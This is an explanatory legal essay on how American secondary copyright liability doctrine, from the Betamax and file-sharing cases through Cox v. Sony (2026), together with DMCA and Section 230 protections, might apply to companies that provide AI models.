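# Secondary Liability and Platform Immunity Applied to AI Model Providers

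## Direct and secondary liability, and who does what in an AI service

Direct liability is legal responsibility for one's own unlawful act, and secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's. A band that performs a song in public without permission directly infringes the songwriter's copyright. American courts have sometimes also held the venue's owner secondarily liable for the band's infringement.

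The distinction between direct and secondary liability matters to companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text, images or other material to produce new material of the same kind on request. A model provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains a model and offers it to others. A model sometimes produces unlawful material, such as a picture that copies a protected film character or a false accusation against a real person. A court may then have to decide whether the provider committed the wrong itself, is liable for a wrong the user committed, or is not liable at all. Judges and legislators made most of the available rules for older technologies and services, such as video recorders, file-sharing networks, websites and internet service providers. The most developed rules are in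 American copyright law, so much of the vocabulary comes from there.

### Answering for one's own act

In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court started from the rule that a copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, distribute and digitally transmit the work, and that anyone who violates one of these rights is an infringer. The owner does not have to prove any fault, whether intention, knowledge or carelessness. *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law* (Reese, 2007) dates the clear rule on this to 1931, when the Supreme Court held that intention to infringe is not essential. Until 1909, a person who sold infringing copies broke the law only if they knew the copies were infringing. Reese points out that people find it fairly easy to know that they may not ride away on a horse they never properly acquired, but much harder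 to know what they may do with a book they bought.

Ignorance of the infringement can now reduce the damages a defendant owes, but it does not remove liability. American copyright owners can claim statutory damages, which Congress set in advance and which require no proof of loss. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), gives the usual range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, with a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Damages—Innocent Infringement*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, defendants can lower the minimum to $200 by proving that they did not know they were infringing and had no reason to believe they were.

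If the images a model generates count as the AI company's own copies, the company is strictly liable for them. It infringes whenever an image reproduces a protected work and no defence applies, however much it spent on preventing that.

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) cites a survey that counted over 150 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies, which generally allege that a company copied works to train its model. In those cases the company plainly did the copying, and the parties argue about whether it had the right to. When a lawsuit is about a model's outputs, the first question is who did the copying.

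### Answering for someone else's act

Boyle and Jenkins (2026), in *Intellectual Property*, the supplement to their law-school casebook, describe secondary liability as falling on a person who did not commit the wrong but encouraged it, made it easier or profited from it. The copyright owner must show that someone else infringed directly, but that alone does not make the defendant liable.

American courts recognise two forms of secondary liability for copyright infringement. Contributory infringement means helping another person to infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that knowing about users' infringement is not enough for contributory liability. The copyright owner must show that the defendant either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning a service with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant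 who had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and who profited directly from the infringement. It does not require knowledge of the infringement, so the owner of a music venue can be liable for a band's choice of songs.

The Copyright Act has no section on secondary liability, so judges made these rules. The Patent Act, by contrast, specifies when a company is liable for inducing or contributing to someone else's infringement. The Congressional Research Service explains that federal courts filled the gap in copyright law from common-law principles and by analogy with patent law. Boyle and Jenkins list three Supreme Court decisions that shaped the doctrine, in 1984, 2005 and 2026, and report that the last surprised copyright experts. Judges can also narrow the rules, and the 2026 majority described itself as "loath to expand" secondary liability beyond the Court's earlier decisions.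 Congress could replace the rules with a statute. Until it does, lawyers for AI companies and copyright owners have no statutory text to interpret and must reason from cases about other technologies.

Secondary liability requires a direct infringer, but the user and the company behind an AI service can each blame the other. In the thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper, a computer scientist, thinks it unlikely that a court would treat both as merely indirect infringers. Without a direct infringer, both would go free. If this prediction is right, and an output does infringe, at least one of them must be a direct infringer. A company that can show that only the user infringed directly then escapes liability unless the copyright owner proves inducement, tailoring, or control and profit. Since the 2026 ruling made contributory claims harder to win, owners have had a stronger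 reason to argue that the output is the company's own copy.

### The parties behind an output

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes the making of an AI output as a supply chain with eight stages. People create works, someone converts them into digital data, someone gathers the data into a training set, and a company trains a model on it. The same company or a different one may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Someone deploys the model in a product that ordinary people can use. A user enters a prompt describing what they want, and the model generates an output. The eighth stage, alignment, has no fixed place in the order. Developers rate prompts and outputs, before and after launch, and adjust the system to make it safer, more helpful and more likely to stay within the law.

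Three parties in this chain matter most in deciding who is liable for an output. The model provider decides what the model learns from and how it behaves, often months before anyone requests the output at issue. A second company may build a product on the model, such as a homework helper or a cartoon-drawing app, and it chooses the audience and the standing instructions sent with every request. The user writes the prompt. One firm often fills the first two roles, as OpenAI does when it runs ChatGPT on its own GPT models.

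Responsibility is hard to assign because the provider's contribution is enormous but general, while the user's may be a single line of text that identifies a particular character or person. Neither contribution alone would have produced the unlawful output.

### What the provider can see and stop

How a provider offers its model determines what it knows about the outputs. A hosted chatbot or image service runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log every prompt and output, block an output, close an account or quickly replace the model with a safer one. An internet service provider, the kind of company in the 2026 case, sees far less of what its customers do. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that such a company can match an internet address to a subscriber's account but cannot tell one customer in a coffee shop from another, or directly control what any of them does online.

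An application programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send requests to the model. The model still runs on the provider's computers, and the provider still receives the text of each request. But the provider's customer is the company that built the product, and the provider may know little about that company's users or what the product shows them. The provider can cut off the whole product for misuse more easily than it can deal with one person who misuses it.

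Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and for practical purposes they are the model. When a provider releases them for download, the model runs on other people's machines, so the provider can no longer see prompts, apply its own controls, or recall the copies. Lee and colleagues note that the makers of many models called "open-source" publish the weights but no information about the training data.

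Whether a provider offers a standalone download or a service also matters outside American copyright law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines when German criminal law makes a provider responsible for child sexual abuse images that users generate. Under its analysis, this choice can affect what the provider may know about such images and who is responsible for assisting the user's crime.

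Providers try to prevent unlawful outputs in two main ways. The first is to train the model to refuse certain requests. This behaviour stays in the weights when the provider releases them, although someone who holds the weights can try to train it away. The second is to run an output filter, which is separate software that checks what the model has generated and can block it before it reaches the user. The filter is part of the service, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get it.

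Neither measure matches the law exactly. The Congressional Research Service mentions that some programs may now decline requests for work "in the style of" a particular artist, but copyright generally protects specific works, not an artist's general style.

### Three examples

**(a) The hosted superhero.** A subscriber pays a monthly fee to an online image service and asks it to draw a famous film superhero. The company that runs the service also trained the model. The service returns a recognisable picture of the hero, which we can assume infringes, since characters sometimes have copyright protection separate from the films in which they appear. Disney, Universal and their affiliates are suing the image company Midjourney over similar pictures of characters from *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and the *Minions* films. The case was still pending in November 2026.

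The picture would not exist without the subscriber's request, but the company's system drew it after training on material the company selected. Courts look for volitional conduct, the act that causes the copy to be made, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* identifies the direct infringer as the party whose actions towards the specific item most proximately caused the infringement. A subscriber who types the hero's name looks like that party. If the subscriber asks only for "a hero in a cape above a city at night" and gets the famous one, the company looks more like the direct infringer. They could also both be direct infringers in the same case. In the vaguer case, the subscriber may never have heard of the film, a difficulty that the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) raises. Direct infringement requires no fault, so that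 ignorance would help the subscriber only with damages.

On the related question of authorship, the US Copyright Office holds that people who only write prompts are not authors of the resulting pictures. It compares their prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, with the machine determining how to carry them out. The artist Jason Allen, who used at least 624 prompts and revisions to make one picture, is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. The Office's view is weak support for concluding that the company behind the machine made the infringing copy, because someone can make a copy without being an author, for example by pressing the button on a photocopier.

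**(b) The invented crime.** A user asks a chatbot about a named person, and the chatbot answers that the person went to prison for fraud. The person committed no fraud and never went to prison, and the training data contains no such claim. The wrong is defamation, a false statement made to at least one other person that damages somebody's reputation. The user is hard to blame, having only asked a question and read the reply. That would change if the user had coaxed the chatbot into the accusation or later repeated it to others.

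The chatbot did not pass on an earlier speaker's words, so the only possible speakers are the model provider and, if it is a different firm, the company that built the chatbot. If neither of them made the statement, nobody did. Secondary liability is of little use to the injured person because there is no human wrongdoer whom either company could have helped. Treating the provider as the speaker would not be enough to make it liable, because American defamation law, unlike copyright, generally requires some fault even from the person who made the statement.

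**(c) The downloaded superhero.** The company in example (a) releases its model's weights, and somebody downloads them, runs the model on a home computer and asks for the same superhero. The picture may be identical, but the company no longer receives the request, runs the machine or takes a fee, and the user looks much more like the sole maker of the copy. The company still chose the training material, without which the model could not draw this hero.

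There may also be someone between the company and the user, such as a hobbyist who fine-tunes the released model to draw superheroes better and puts the new version online. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* concludes that, under German criminal law, responsibility for assisting the user moves mainly to whoever last modified the model, because the original developer is further removed from the user's act. A copyright owner might try to avoid this problem by arguing that the weights themselves contain a copy of the character, so that publishing them would be the company's own act, whatever anyone later did with them.

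These cases turn on three questions:

1. Whose act is the output: the user's, the provider's, or both?
2. If it is the user's, what makes the provider answer for it?
3. When does a statute bar a claim that would otherwise succeed?

Two American statutes are relevant to the last of these. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers online services a safe harbour, protecting them from copyright liability if they meet conditions such as removing infringing material after notice. Section 230, enacted in 1996, prevents claimants from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In example (b), Section 230's protection would therefore depend on who provided the accusation.

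## The video recorder and file-sharing cases

Lawsuits over the home video recorder, and later over music-sharing programs, led American courts to decide when a company is liable for its customers' copying. Copyright owners sued the companies that supplied these products rather than the people who made the copies. The companies replied that their products also had lawful uses, an argument that AI model providers can make too.

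### Selling a machine that can copy

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video tape recorder. The machine had its own tuner, so an owner could record one channel while watching another, and a timer that could start a recording when nobody was home. The studios wanted damages from Sony and an injunction to stop it from making and selling the machine, but they sought nothing from the people who made the recordings. Sony won at trial, lost on appeal, and won 5–4 in the Supreme Court in January 1984.

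Justice Stevens, writing for the majority in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), relied on the trial court's findings about how owners used their Betamax video recorders. Both sides had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978. Most mainly used the Betamax for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once at a better time and then erasing it. A substantial number also kept libraries of tapes.

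The studios relied on a 1911 case about a film of *Ben Hur*. The Supreme Court had held the film's producer liable after he used the book without permission, sold the film to dealers who arranged public showings, and advertised it for that purpose. The studios took this to mean that anyone who supplies the means of infringing, and encourages it by advertising, is liable. Stevens disagreed because the producer had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied only a recorder and the programmes came from the studios' own broadcasts. An AI image service falls somewhere between the two. Its provider sells a general tool, but the picture of the superhero comes from the provider's own model and not from a third party.

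Sony's only contact with its customers was at the time of sale. The trial court had found that Sony's employees took no part in the recording and that no evidence linked the witnesses' recordings to Sony's advertisements. The remaining claim was that Sony had sold the machine with constructive knowledge of infringement, meaning it should have known that some buyers would infringe. Stevens could find no copyright case imposing liability on that basis, so he looked to patent law.

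The Patent Act makes it unlawful to sell a component knowing that it is specially made for infringing someone's patent. It exempts the seller of a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". Without the exemption, a patent owner could stop the sale of ordinary goods that the patent does not cover because some buyers use them to infringe. The Court had said in a 1912 patent case that such a rule "would block the wheels of commerce". Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim, which would have given them power over a machine in which they held no rights. He therefore ruled that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes, and added that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

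Time-shifting met that standard for two reasons. First, many copyright owners did not mind it. Recordings of sports made up 7.3% of Betamax use, and representatives of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection. The studios that sued owned well under a tenth of television programming. Second, even when the owner did object, time-shifting was fair use under the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Viewers were recording free broadcasts for private use, and the studios had not proved that this was likely to harm them.

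Stevens declined to "give precise content to the question of how much use is commercially significant" because time-shifting would have satisfied any version of the test. Twenty years later, judges and lawyers were still arguing about how much use was enough.

### Running a service that finds the songs

Sony had no further contact with a Betamax after it was sold, but Napster took part in every search its users made. A user installed Napster's free program, registered a name and put music files in a folder. The program sent the file names, but not the music, to Napster's servers. When another user searched for a song or an artist, the servers checked an index of file names from everyone then online and gave the searcher's computer the internet address of a computer that held the song. The file then passed directly from one user to the other. The trial court found that as many as 87% of the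 files on offer might be copyrighted.

The Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) dealt with a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a company before trial. The appeals court agreed that Napster's users were infringing directly, and it rejected the argument that downloading songs to decide whether to buy them was fair use. It then applied the contributory infringement rule of the time, under which anyone who knows of the infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable.

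Napster knew that its users were sharing pirated music. The record industry's trade association had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster had apparently removed the users who offered them, but the songs were still available. Sean Parker, one of its founders, had written that it needed to remain ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music".

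The court separated "the architecture of the Napster system" from the company's conduct in running it. It thought the trial judge had looked too much at what people were doing with the system and too little at what it could do, and it refused to infer knowledge merely because people can use file-sharing to infringe. Without specific information about infringement, an operator is not liable just because its system lets people exchange copyrighted files. But an operator who learns of specific infringing material and "fails to purge such material from the system" contributes to the infringement. Napster had that information and could have blocked the suppliers, but it left the files up. The court readily found material contribution, the requirement of real help, because users could not have found the music so easily without Napster's index. It also thought Napster was likely to be vicariously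 liable.

This made the central index a legal weakness, since it gave copyright owners somewhere to send notices and gave Napster the means to act on them. The course text *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* describes how, after the injunction, programmers quickly wrote new programs that served the same users without a central directory. It asks students whether this was a wicked way of encouraging infringement or "sensible risk management".

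John Deep, who ran Aimster, tried a different defence. Aimster worked through instant-messaging services such as AOL's, and its software encrypted everything users sent one another. Its server searched the computers of online users for a requested song and told a computer that had it to send it. For $4.95 a month, members of Club Aimster could download any of the forty most popular songs with one click. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples of file-sharing, including some that the record industry had already complained about.

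Judge Posner's opinion for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003) upheld an injunction that had shut down the Aimster file-sharing service. He explained, quoting a law professor, that the law lets copyright owners sue those who contribute to infringement because suing thousands of individuals is "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem". But he accepted neither side's account of how far this liability extends.

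The record companies argued that the *Sony* decision protects makers of products but not operators of services. They said an operator should be liable once it knows of infringement, because it has a continuing relationship with its customers and can monitor them. Posner agreed that the ability to prevent infringement matters but did not consider it decisive. AOL's messaging service, for example, also carried some infringing files. If finding and stopping them were very burdensome, the record companies' rule could shut down the service or give copyright owners control of it. Posner thought the Napster judges had been wrong to suggest that knowledge of specific infringing uses is enough by itself for liability.

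Deep claimed he only had to show that people could use Aimster lawfully. Posner answered both sides with a comparison from criminal law. A shop that sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, even if the owner knows that some customers are prostitutes. The owner of a massage parlour does aid prostitution if the staff sell only sex, even though they could give massages. Sony was like the dress shop, while a company whose product people use only to infringe is like the massage parlour, even if they could use the product lawfully.

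For cases in between, Posner said that a court needs "some estimate of the respective magnitudes of these uses". He himself thought of five possible lawful uses of Aimster, such as new bands giving up their copyright to attract listeners, or a traveller downloading a copy of a CD left at home. The test was how probable such uses were, and Aimster had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used it lawfully. Posner then added a requirement that Stevens had not imposed on Sony. If a service's infringing uses are substantial, it must show that eliminating them or reducing them substantially would have been "disproportionately costly", even if it also has lawful uses. Sony could have redesigned its recorder, for instance by leaving out the fast-forward function that let viewers skip advertisements, but the majority in 1984 had not discussed this.

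Deep also argued that encryption prevented him from knowing what his users copied. Posner replied that "[w]illful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law", so a person who strongly suspects wrongdoing and arranges not to learn the details is treated as knowing them. Posner did not consider encryption suspicious in itself, since it protects privacy and businesses want it. But Aimster had not shown that being unable to read its users' messages added anything important to the service or saved it much money. Aimster also could not use the safe harbours of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. All of them require a service to do what it reasonably can against repeat infringers, and Aimster had shown them how to infringe more easily.

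Posner's test depends on evidence of how people use a service and what it would cost to stop the infringing uses. A company that hosts an AI model and logs its users' prompts can provide that evidence much more easily than one that publishes the weights.

### Promoting infringement

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that had no central index. Grokster's program used a network that turned some users' computers into temporary indexes. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one user's computer to the next. Neither company knew when anyone copied a particular file. Both companies conceded that most downloads infringed copyright, and a statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted works.

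The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for the two companies without a trial. It read *Sony* to mean that a distributor whose product has substantial lawful uses is liable only if it knows of specific infringements and fails to act. A distributor of software that runs without a central server could never have that knowledge. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first music file-sharing case in which a court had shielded the software companies from liability.

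In June 2005, in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, the Supreme Court unanimously set the decision aside. Justice Souter (2005) explained that the lower court had turned *Sony*'s limited rule into a general protection. *Sony* stops a court from presuming that a company intends infringement merely because it designed or sold a product with substantial lawful uses, but it does not require the court to ignore other evidence of intent. Souter took a second rule, on inducement, from patent law. A company that distributes a device in order to promote infringing uses of it is liable when people then infringe with it. The copyright owner can prove that purpose by "clear expression or other affirmative steps" that the company took to encourage infringement.

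Souter put limits on the rule to protect ordinary business. Knowing that customers could infringe, or even that they do, is not enough to make a distributor liable, and neither is giving them technical support or updates. Liability requires "purposeful, culpable expression and conduct". He picked out three kinds of evidence that the two companies had crossed that line:

1. They courted former Napster users. StreamCast distributed a Napster-compatible program and advertised it to Napster's users as Napster's legal troubles grew. One advertisement that it drafted asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would bring publicity. Grokster arranged for people who searched the web for "Napster" to find its own site, and sent out a newsletter promoting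 its access to popular copyrighted music.
2. They built no filter. Neither company tried to develop any tool to reduce infringement. StreamCast turned down another company's offer to help monitor it, and blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it believed were trying to monitor its network.
3. Their income grew with infringing use. Both programs were free, and the companies sold advertising that appeared while people used them. More use meant more advertising revenue, and most of the use was infringing.

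These kinds of evidence did not carry equal weight. Souter wrote that the advertising income "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent", and many lawful businesses depend on advertising. In footnote 12, he wrote that without other evidence of intent, a court cannot hold a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps" against infringement when its device has substantial lawful uses, because such a ruling "would tread too close to the Sony safe harbor". The lack of a filter can therefore support other evidence of intent but cannot establish liability by itself. This matters later for the question of how much a provider gains by training its model to refuse.

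The companies' approach to Napster's users was thus the core of the case. Some of the most damaging evidence came from plans and internal messages, and the record did not show whether StreamCast had ever released some of the advertisements. Souter thought this material was still good evidence, because a message matters in an inducement case mainly as proof of the defendant's purpose. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that StreamCast had induced infringement.

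### How much lawful use is enough

Because the inducement claim was enough to decide the appeal, Souter did not say whether *Sony* would have protected the two companies without the evidence of purpose. Six other justices addressed that question and split evenly. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy joined Justice Ginsburg's opinion, while Justice O'Connor and Justice Stevens, who had written the 1984 *Sony* opinion, joined Justice Breyer's.

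Breyer and Ginsburg drew different conclusions from the same figures. An expert for the film and music companies had classed 75% of the files on Grokster as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing. Breyer treated most of the remaining 10% as lawful and pointed out that only about 9% of Betamax recordings had been of the kind the Court called authorised in 1984. Ginsburg replied that the expert had lacked the information to say what the remaining files were. She also contrasted the studios in the Sony case, which held less than a tenth of television programming, with the companies suing Grokster, which allegedly controlled 70% or 75% of the material its users exchanged. Banning the Betamax would have defeated the wishes of many owners who welcomed recording, and it is harder to say that about banning Grokster.

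Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdote. The film archivist Richard Prelinger had declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films through programs like Grokster, but then testified, "I have no understanding of Grokster." She added that a large number of lawful copies proves little if there are far more infringing ones. She also wanted judges to look at the defendants' own products. She thought the lower courts had confused these with peer-to-peer technology in general, which universities and libraries use for ordinary work.

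Breyer emphasized the word "capable" in *Sony*. He thought a product qualifies for protection if substantial lawful uses are likely to develop, and he expected people to exchange more and more research papers, old films and podcasts through file-sharing software. On his reading, *Sony* protects a technology unless people will use it "almost exclusively to infringe copyrights". He argued that inventors can apply that rule before they launch a product, whereas Ginsburg's demand for firmer evidence would mean long trials and the risk of huge damages if an inventor guessed wrong. He also doubted that judges could settle technical disputes. The film and music companies said it was easy to filter infringing files out of Grokster's software, and several computer science professors said it was not. Under *Sony*, a judge would not necessarily have to decide who was right. Breyer conceded that Grokster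 itself might have no interest in lawful uses, but he thought the rule existed to protect technology in general rather than companies like Grokster.

Ginsburg denied that the 1984 opinion contained any such near-exclusivity test, and the text supports her, since Stevens expressly declined to say how much lawful use was enough. Breyer's reading fits the result in that case better, because the Court accepted a small share of authorised recording as significant. But the majority also found that unauthorised time-shifting was fair use, so Sony's lawful uses went beyond the authorised 9%. A general chatbot has so many lawful uses that it would pass under either reading. The disagreement matters more for a narrow product, such as a model that a hobbyist fine-tuned to draw one studio's superheroes.

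### Knowledge and simple measures

Two years after the Grokster decision, the Ninth Circuit again considered the role of knowledge in secondary liability, in a case involving Google's image search. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models, and other websites copied the photographs without permission. Google's search results showed small versions stored on its own servers and linked to the full-size copies stored on those websites. Perfect 10 sent Google complaints from May 2001 to 2005.

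Judge Ikuta (2007), in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, accepted that Google could not be liable merely for the design of its search engine or for failing to develop technology that automatically avoids infringing images. The Supreme Court had described contributory infringement as intentional, and Google had not encouraged anyone to infringe copyright. Ikuta therefore turned to general tort law, which treats people as intending a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Under that rule, a court could impute intent to Google if Google knew that specific images were infringing and kept leading people to them.

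Ikuta held that the operator of a computer system can be liable when it actually knows that "specific infringing material is available" there, can "take simple measures to prevent further damage", and continues to provide access. Contrary to the trial court's view, the operator need not have promoted the infringing sites or sent them money. Google substantially helped those sites reach a worldwide audience, and that was enough, even though it gave every other site the same help. Ikuta did not find Google liable but sent the case back, because the parties disagreed about whether Perfect 10's notices were adequate, how Google had responded, and whether it had any reasonable and feasible way to stop providing access.

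Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com went further than any other decision in this line in basing liability on knowledge and inaction. Napster had run a service whose main attraction was copyrighted music, and Aimster had taught its users to infringe, but Google's search engine was a general tool that served lawful sites on the same terms. Ikuta treated knowledge of infringement combined with a failure to prevent it as intent, which is hard to reconcile with Souter's opinion in Grokster. Souter had written that knowing about actual infringement is not enough to make a distributor liable, and that failing to prevent it is not enough without other evidence of intent.

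### What the Supreme Court had not decided in 2005

Ikuta could make this argument because the Supreme Court had decided *Grokster* on inducement alone. Law Journal Newsletters' *MGM v. Grokster Inducement Theory Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2005), published the month after the ruling, pointed out that the Court had done so instead of clarifying *Sony*.

The Court therefore left unsettled how much lawful use a product needs for *Sony* to protect it. The film and music companies had asked the Court to hold that *Sony* does not protect a product that people use "principally" to infringe. Souter left the point "for a day when that may be required", and neither concurrence had a majority. The Court also had not said whether the rule covers services. Sony sold machines, and Grokster and StreamCast gave away software. Posner had applied the rule to a service, but in 2007 Ikuta only assumed that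 it could apply to a search engine.

The Court had also not ruled on Posner's requirement that a service show that preventing infringement would be disproportionately costly. Footnote 12 makes that requirement doubtful where a service has substantial lawful uses, but the footnote refers to devices, and Aimster had proved no lawful use. In another footnote, Souter declined to consider the film and music companies' additional argument for vicarious liability.

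The last open question was whether a company that has not promoted infringement becomes liable if it learns of specific infringements and keeps serving the people responsible. The Ninth Circuit had said yes in the Napster case, and Posner had called that a mistake. Souter had decided only that a company that induces infringement can be liable without such knowledge. The Supreme Court answered no in March 2026, when it ruled for the internet service provider Cox (Crouch 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*).

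## Cox v. Sony: knowledge is not enough

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million American subscribers. In 2018 Sony Music Entertainment and other large music companies sued Cox, rather than individual subscribers, over songs that some subscribers had shared illegally. They argued that Cox was liable because it kept serving accounts it knew people were using to infringe.

The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal uploads and downloads and traces them to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox sent a subscriber a warning after the second notice. If more notices followed, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber called and listened to a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could close the account.

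Cox rarely closed accounts for infringement. During the period at issue, it closed 32 for that reason and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony also produced statements in which Cox employees complained about the infringement notices and preferred to protect subscriber revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. The U.S. Supreme Court described both sides' versions without choosing between them.

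In 2019 a jury in Virginia found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works. It also found the infringement wilful, which raised the maximum statutory damages to $1.5 billion, and awarded $1 billion. That was almost $100,000 per infringement, according to Stohr in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed part of the verdict in 2024. It held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online and so did not profit directly from infringement. But it upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had supplied its service knowing that particular customers would use it to infringe, and it sent the case back for a jury to reassess the damages. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review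 the decision, and it agreed to hear only Cox's appeal. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists a federal government lawyer among those who argued for Cox. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox.

### Two ways to prove intent

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion for seven justices. He began by noting that the Copyright Act has no provision on secondary liability. He reasoned that when Congress wants to impose such liability, it ordinarily does so in the text of a statute. The Court would therefore keep to the forms its earlier decisions had recognised.

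He wrote that under those decisions, a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to infringement.

Thomas then argued that knowledge alone cannot prove intent. In the 1911 case about the *Ben Hur* film, the Court had said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans was not enough. He cited the 1984 *Sony* decision and footnote 12 of *Grokster*, on the failure to prevent infringement, for the same point. He concluded that the Fourth Circuit had created a new form of liability by relying on Cox's knowledge and its failure to close accounts.

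Justice Thomas applied the rule to Cox by noting that Sony had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement and that people use internet access for many lawful purposes. He took his definitions of inducement and tailoring from Justice Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster* but did not say whether he shared her view that courts should demand firm evidence of lawful use. Internet access would pass any version of the test, so the Court again left open how much lawful use is enough.

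Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority "seemingly" rejected the older material contribution test. Thomas never named the test, but his rule is incompatible with it. Judge Ikuta's 2007 ruling on Google's image search is also hard to reconcile with his rule, since it relied on knowledge and inaction.

Thomas cited Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that Cox had not encouraged infringement, because it had "repeatedly discouraged" it, but he did not make them a condition of winning. Sony's inducement claim would have failed even without them, since Sony had no evidence of promotion, and a general service does not become tailored to infringement when its operator ignores complaints. Thomas also wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and "insufficient action to prevent" infringement, and his reliance on footnote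 12 suggests that this protects even a company that does nothing. A record of discouraging infringement would matter more if the copyright owner had some evidence of promotion and a jury had to decide what the company intended.

### Sotomayor and the common law

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox had neither induced infringement nor sold a service tailored to it, but disagreed that these were the only routes to liability. In its 1984 decision, the Court had held that Congress's silence does not rule out secondary liability, and had looked to other areas of law to decide how far that liability extends. In *Grokster*, it had written that the 1984 decision did not exclude fault-based rules derived from judge-made common law. Sotomayor complained that the majority did not mention this passage.

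She has the better reading of *Grokster*. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the outcome but says the majority "mischaracterizes precedent" and "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". Thomas's stronger point is that copyright owners who want a broader rule can ask Congress for one.

Sotomayor was referring to the common-law rule of aiding and abetting, which makes people liable if they knowingly help a wrongdoer and intend the wrong to succeed. The Court had applied it in 2023 to social media companies that hosted terrorist material. Sotomayor explained that a court can sometimes infer the necessary intent from knowledge. For example, a person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want it to happen. Ikuta had applied the same principle of tort law to Google.

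Sotomayor voted for Cox, however, because she required the knowledge to be specific. She relied on a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers were selling guns unlawfully, but Mexico could not point to particular sales or show that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible. MarkMonitor's notices were also not specific enough, because they identified an internet connection but not the person using it. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own. Sotomayor concluded that the evidence showed at most that Cox was indifferent to infringement, not that it intended to help.

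A company that hosts an AI model usually knows more than Cox did. If the same subscriber keeps asking for the same film superhero, the company's logs could show which account made the requests and what the model returned. Sotomayor's test would therefore create a greater risk of liability for that company than it did for Cox. Only two justices supported the test, though, and lower courts must follow the majority.

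### The safe harbour that Cox had lost

Sotomayor's other objection was that the majority had made part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) pointless. Congress passed the act in 1998 as a compromise. Copyright owners feared that the internet would make copying too easy, and technology companies feared that uncertain liability would stop them from offering lawful services. Section 512 of the copyright statute gives online services a safe harbour for four activities:

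- carrying data between other people, as Cox does;
- caching, which means keeping temporary copies of other people's material to deliver it faster;
- storing material at a user's direction, as YouTube does;
- linking to material elsewhere, as a search engine does.

A company that meets the conditions does not owe damages for infringement that results from the protected activity, and courts can issue only limited orders against it. It must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". A company that stores users' material must also operate a notice-and-takedown system. It appoints an agent to receive copyright owners' notices, which identify the work and the infringing copy, and it must then remove the copy promptly. If the user objects, the company generally puts the material back unless the owner sues. A host does not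 have to search for infringement, but it must act if it learns of infringement without a notice. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

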